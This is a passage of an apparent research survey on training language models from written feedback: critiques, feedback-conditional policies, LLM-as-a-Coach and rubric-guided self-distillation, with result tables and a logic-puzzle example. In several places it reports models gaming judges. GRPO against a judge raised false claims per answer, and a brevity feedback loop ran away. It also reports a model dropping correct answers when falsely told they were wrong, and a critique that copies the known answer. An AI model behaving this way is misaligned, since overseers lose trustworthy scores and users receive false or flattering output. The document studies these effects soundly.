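Revealing the answer can also make the resulting reasoning worse to train on. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning written with and without the answer in view. A model that can see the answer tends to state it early and argue towards it. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning 48.7 per cent of the time when the model could see it and 36.5 per cent of the time when it could not. Models trained on reasoning written with the answer in view wrote longer solutions to new problems and got fewer of the problems right, apparently because they had seen little reasoning towards an unknown answer.

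*One Symptom, Three Levers* proposes that in such cases extra information helps only if the student could work it out for itself when the information is gone. It cites an experiment in which a strong model taught a weaker one. The student scored 59.5 per cent on a set of exam questions when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0 when it had no extra information and 71.3 when it had hints about the steps without the calculations. Kara and Ersoy's critiques are a difficult case for this rule. They end with the complete corrected solution and its answer, yet they worked better than the reference, so the content around the answer evidently matters too.

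Several methods try to keep the correct answer out of the critique. *MulFeRL* (2026) tells its critic to name errors and suggest repairs without giving the answer, and *In-Place Feedback* (2025) masks any passage that reveals it. The filter in the *Feedback Friction* experiments removed only the final answer, so a critique could still contain all the intermediate steps.

### One solution, four comments

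One puzzle in Maniparambil and colleagues' paper has six islanders, each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Liam denies the claim "Yara is a knave if and only if Yara is a knight". Qwen3-1.7B correctly works out that this claim is always false. It then writes "Therefore, Liam's statement is false" and concludes that Liam is a knave. But Liam's statement is the denial of that claim, so it is true and Liam is a knight. This error leads to others, and the final answer is wrong about five of the six islanders.

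| Comment | What the generator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Verdict only: "Your answer is wrong." | Try again. There are 64 possible answers, and the comment rules out one. |
| Answer: "Yara, Liam, Sophia and Noah are knights. Peter and Bob are knaves." | Copy the answer, or work backwards from it to find the mistake. |
| Location: "Look again at 'Therefore, Liam's statement is false.'" | Keep the reasoning before that sentence and recheck one step. |
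| Location with reason: the same, and "Liam denies a claim that is always false, so the statement is true." | Correct the step, then redo the conclusions that depend on it. |

The verdict can also make a generator abandon correct answers. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model by telling it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of its correct answers and fixed only about 6 per cent of its wrong ones, as if it had been told to change something. In the puzzle, the generator might change its answer about Yara, the one islander it had classified correctly.

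If the generator copies the answer, training will reinforce whatever reasoning comes before the copied line. In the ablation on these puzzles, quotations without reasons produced the weakest correction, even though the location alone should be enough for a careful reader, because a statement that is not false must be true. The reason supplies the missing step. It is also the only one of the four comments that could help directly with other puzzles, which will contain more denials of impossible claims.

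Qwen3-1.7B's own critique of this solution, written with access to the reference, falls far short of what a critique needs to say. It lists five "errors" but describes each quoted statement as correct, then copies the known answer.

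## Training on comments without a score: feedback-conditional policies and LLM-as-a-Coach

Nearly every method so far uses a score somewhere in training, if only to choose which answers the generator learns from. Two newer methods update the weights without one. A feedback-conditional policy is given a comment and learns to write an answer that fits it. LLM-as-a-Coach turns a critic's assessment into advice and trains the generator to behave as if it had read that advice. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much they compress feedback. Feedback-conditional training compresses it least because it keeps the whole comment, and preference training compresses it most because it reduces each judgment to a single number.

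### Asking for an answer that earns praise

To train a feedback-conditional policy, the trainer puts the critic's comment in front of the task and fine-tunes the generator to produce the answer that received it. The objective is to maximize

average of log P(answer, given the task and the comment)

over good and bad answers alike. After training, the user puts a favorable comment such as "correct and clear" before a question, and the model writes the kind of answer that earned such comments. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, had already conditioned a model on written feedback. As Hübotter and colleagues point out, the comment here is a goal for an answer not yet written, whereas in SDPO it is information about an attempt already made.

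By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model would satisfy

P(answer, given task and comment) ∝ P(answer, given task) × P(comment, given task and answer)

Suppose the generator solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, and the critic writes "correct and clear" about 80 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Then 24 per cent of all answers are right and get that comment, and 3.5 per cent are wrong and get it. A model asked for a "correct and clear" answer would therefore be right 87 per cent of the time. Real models gain much less, because the generator has to choose its first words before anyone can know what comment the finished answer will get.

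*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* tests the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with the small model GPT-5-nano as the critic.

1. The generator answers each question eight times. The researchers drop questions where all eight answers are right or all are wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.
2. GPT-5-nano comments on both, and the generator learns from the pairs of answers and comments.
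3. In an online stage, the generator answers new questions with a favorable comment in front. GPT-5-nano comments on the results, and the trainer pairs each answer with its new comment.

If the generator makes a mistake when asked for a "correct and clear" answer, the third step pairs that answer with criticism, so the model learns that the answer did not fit that description. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

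| Training | Mathematics (5 tests) | General reasoning (3 tests) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 | 38.6 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 | 38.5 |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 | 38.8 |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 | 39.0 |

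With both stages, the method tied with the best reward-based training. GRPO learned from GPT-5-nano's scores out of 10 so that both methods had the same critic. GRPO might have done better on the mathematics problems with an ordinary answer checker.

The comment strongly affects what the trained model writes. On MATH500, the model from the first stage scored 68.5 per cent when given a favorable comment before answering and 17.1 per cent when given a scathing one. Learning from wrong answers did little harm because the comments marked them as wrong. Training the model to predict the comments instead of the answers lowered its mathematics average to 9.1 per cent. RLTF-FM also trains the model to predict comments, but combines this with reinforcement learning on the task.

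Training without a score still led to a runaway feedback loop. When some favorable comments praised conciseness, the generator wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and shortened them further. The researchers had to remove comments about length.

The experiment used verifiers, conversion to scores and data filtering, although the paper describes the method as working without them. Known answers determined which questions and answers to keep, and GPT-5-nano saw the known answer when it wrote its comments. Its scores also determined which comments counted as favorable. The result shows that the update doesn't need a numerical score, but it leaves open whether a developer could use the method without known answers.

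The same caution applies to a promising result with casual comments in the style of "I think you are right, but your solution is really long". Training on these comments reached 32.8 per cent in mathematics, compared with 35.3 per cent for comments in a professional reviewer's style under the same settings. But GPT-5-nano was given the known answer when it wrote both kinds, and real users often don't know whether an answer is right.

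### Two good answers with the same score

The case for dropping the score is stronger for open-ended tasks, where there is no known answer. Developers often judge responses to these tasks with a rubric, a list of checkable criteria for a particular prompt. In one example from the LLM-as-a-Coach training data, a caterer has a recipe for 12 portions and needs 150. The rubric's criteria are correct quantities, clear instructions, every ingredient and a readable layout.

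Suppose the answer must multiply the recipe's 4 tablespoons of oil by 12.5. A judge might give two good answers the same score, although each could improve in a different way.

| Answer | Score out of 10 | Useful comment |
|---|---|---|
| A neat list that includes "50 tablespoons of oil" | 8 | Convert large amounts into units that a cook would measure. |
| "3⅛ cups of oil" and other correct amounts, all in one long paragraph | 8 | Put the amounts in a list that a cook can check while working. |

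GRPO gives both answers the same advantage, so the generator learns neither lesson.

Small differences between scores can also be noise. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 scored creative stories out of 100, and its repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. With that much noise, if one story deserves 3 points more than another, scoring each one once would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

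### From judge to coach

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, keep the critic's words and discard its number.

1. The generator answers a prompt.
2. The coach assesses the answer against the rubric and writes general advice for similar tasks.
3. A frozen copy of the untrained generator receives the advice and the prompt, and acts as the teacher.
4. The trainer moves the generator's probabilities towards the teacher's.

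This is self-distillation with the same kind of loss as SDPO, but the teacher receives general advice instead of an error message or a solution. In one example, the generator writes a travel-guide chapter in which Morocco has "amazing food and amazing culture". The coach advises using varied descriptions and concrete sensory details. After training, the generator no longer needs the coach's advice.

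The generators were Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, trained on 7,500 prompts from real users. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics. The coach was either the untrained generator or GPT-4o. In the comparison runs, the same model judged the responses with the same rubrics, and GRPO used its scores from 1 to 10. The table shows the runs in which the untrained generator gave the feedback.

| Benchmark | Qwen3: untrained | Score | Advice | OLMo: untrained | Score | Advice |
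|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, held-out prompts | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 34.5 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 50.8 |
| WildBench (−100 to 100) | 17.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 | 39.0 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| ArenaHard (win rate) | 29.1 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 26.2 |
| Creative writing | 73.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

Including the runs with GPT-4o, advice beat scores in 18 of 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Most of the leads were small. They averaged 0.9 points on the held-out prompts and were largest on AlpacaEval and WildBench, which use prompts from outside the training set. On the training prompts themselves, advice produced a smaller gain than scores. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that training with GRPO had taught the model to raise its judge's scores in ways that did not carry over to other prompts.

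They also calculate that 1,024 tokens of advice could carry up to 17,600 bits, compared with 3.3 for a score from 1 to 10, though they note that this is an upper limit and not a measure of useful information. In an ablation with a smaller generator, they limited the coach to ten possible pieces of advice, which also carry at most 3.3 bits. This version scored 66.3 on the held-out prompts, below the 67.7 from training on the judge's score, so a score can be more useful than advice with the same upper limit.

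### What the coach adds to the rubric

The same ablation tested whether the coach needs to read the answer at all. Its generator was Qwen3-1.7B and its coach Qwen3-4B.

| Training signal | Held-out prompts | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Judge's score | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Teacher sees the full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Teacher sees only the rubric | 68.1 | 65.6 |
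| Teacher sees general advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The rubric alone, which contains no comment on the generator's answer, accounted for 3.3 of the 3.8 points gained. General advice helped more clearly on IFEval, where the full critique and the rubric alone both made the model worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that evaluation text makes the teacher write like a critic instead of like someone doing the task.

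*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) relies on the rubric alone, with no judge during training. The teacher sees the rubric, but the generator does not. Across four Qwen models, scores on two medical tests rose by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On two science tests, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points, respectively. GRPO needed about 2.6 million judge calls per model for the two subjects.

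With a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, GRPO tied on the medical prompts for Qwen2.5-7B and won on the science prompts, 39.2 to 35.9. Some of the apparent advantage of dropping the score may therefore come from the weak judge used in the original comparison.

The rubric method also achieved only a small part of the gain that came from showing the model the rubric directly. Showing an untrained model the medical rubrics raised its scores by 43 to 46 points, and training achieved about a fifth of that gain. In science, training achieved about a ninth of the corresponding gain. Training with a rubric still worked better than training with a sample answer written with the rubric in view, probably because a single answer may miss some of the criteria.

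Training against the judge made answers less accurate, which the rubric scores did not show. In a check of medical answers, GRPO raised the number of factual claims per answer from 15.8 to 38.4 and the share of false ones from 30.5 to 45.1 per cent, so false claims per answer rose from about 5 to 17. The rubric method also increased false claims, but only to about 9 per answer. A language model checked the claims, so Rezaei and colleagues treat these figures as supporting evidence.

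### Bad advice with nothing to filter it

LLM-as-a-Coach does not test whether its advice improves an answer. If the coach recommends a more confident tone where the facts are uncertain, the teacher favors confident wording and the generator learns to use it. ILF would at least compare several refinements before choosing one, and GRPO would lower the probability of the confident answer if that answer scored badly.

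The frozen teacher limits the damage, since it is just the untrained generator given some advice. When Ye and colleagues replaced the teacher with the latest generator after each pass through the data, Qwen3-8B's score on held-out prompts rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but its accuracy on IFEval fell from 83.1 to 74.9 per cent. Mixing in general prompts without advice raised it to 79.9 per cent. The training signal would not have revealed the loss, which appeared only in a separate test.

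Training may still work when some comments are wrong. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) trained an agent in a simple simulated world with comments on whether to keep or change each action. Training still worked when only 70 per cent of the comments were correct, compared with about 50 per cent for random comments. But the researchers made comments wrong by reversing them at random, so the result may not hold for a coach that always prefers confident answers.

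A coach also needs to know enough about the task. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), agents learned from critiques by a stronger model that could see the correct actions and the evaluation criteria. Withholding this information from the critic lowered the agents' success by 7.5 per cent on average. Replacing the critic's detailed instructions with minimal ones made much less difference.

### Learning to Coach

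One way to get better advice is to train the coach on whether its advice works, which requires a score again. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) freezes the generator and trains only the coach. The coach reads an attempt and writes eight alternative sets of notes, and the generator tries again with each. GRPO then rewards the notes that led to a correct answer or a won game. This method is similar to CTRL, and its gains also last only while the coach is available.

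The tasks were mathematics and two text games, FrozenLake and Sokoban. Some of the games' rules were left out so that the player had to discover them. The table shows success rates in per cent after one round of coaching.

| Generator and task | No coach | Untrained coach | Coach trained on this task | Coach trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake | 7.4 | 23.4 | 65.4 | 26.3 |
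| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 3.8 | 7.6 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2026 | – | 35.9 | – | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | – | 61.6 | – | 63.4 |

Coaching skill learned on mathematics transferred only slightly to other tasks, including IFEval. On FrozenLake, training on mathematics added 2.9 points to the untrained coach's result, while training on the game itself added 42. The gains on AIME amount to about half a problem out of 30.

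The coach's notes transferred badly between mathematics problems. When Qwen3-1.7B received notes from a different problem, its accuracy fell from 64.4 to 51.3 per cent, even with a trained coach. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose slightly, from 77.2 to 78.4 per cent. Notes transferred much better between maps of the same game, because the maps share rules that the player has to discover.

Two notes in the paper show how general advice can go wrong. The first covers a single FrozenLake map and lists its holes and the exact moves to the goal, so the generator only has to copy the moves. The second is meant for every map, but it also recommends a fixed path, described as free of obstacles, that leads into a hole on the first note's map.

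With ten attempts per problem, coaching raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in mathematics from 67.7 to 82.6 per cent, while doubling the length limit for a single answer gave 77.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues did not compare coaching with a majority vote over ten independent answers.

### Where the scores remain

None of these methods does without scores entirely.

| Method | Scores or known answers in training | Scores in choosing and testing the model |
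|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditional policy | Choose the questions, answers and favorable comments, and inform the critic | Known answers |
| LLM-as-a-Coach | The coach writes a score before its advice, but the update ignores it | GPT-4o's scores, averaged over the three best checkpoints |
| Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation | None | GPT-5.4's scores, which also choose the checkpoint |
| Learning to Coach | Correctness of the next attempt trains the coach | Known answers and game results |

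In the LLM-as-a-Coach experiments, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, coached half of the runs and judged every benchmark except IFEval. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges' preference for output from their own model family shifted scores on a medical benchmark by up to 10 points, which is more than any lead in the LLM-as-a-Coach experiments.

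The overlap between coach and judge probably doesn't explain the lead over training on scores. On AlpacaEval, the lead was larger when the generator coached itself (2.7 and 4.9 points) than when GPT-4o did (−0.8 and 3.8). But GPT-4o's rubrics shaped the advice in every run, and advice may pass on GPT-4o's preferences more fully than a score does. Ye and colleagues say they saw the same trends with a stronger judge, but they give no figures. Rezaei and colleagues avoid the most direct overlap by using different models as the training judge and the final judge.

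Progress is also harder to track without a score. In self-distillation, a falling loss shows that the generator is becoming more like its advised teacher, which is an improvement only if the advice is good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. It also proposes a measure that needs no judge. The model writes answers given the rubric, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. However, rubric-guided self-distillation trains the generator to close a very similar gap, so a developer using that method would still need a separate judge.
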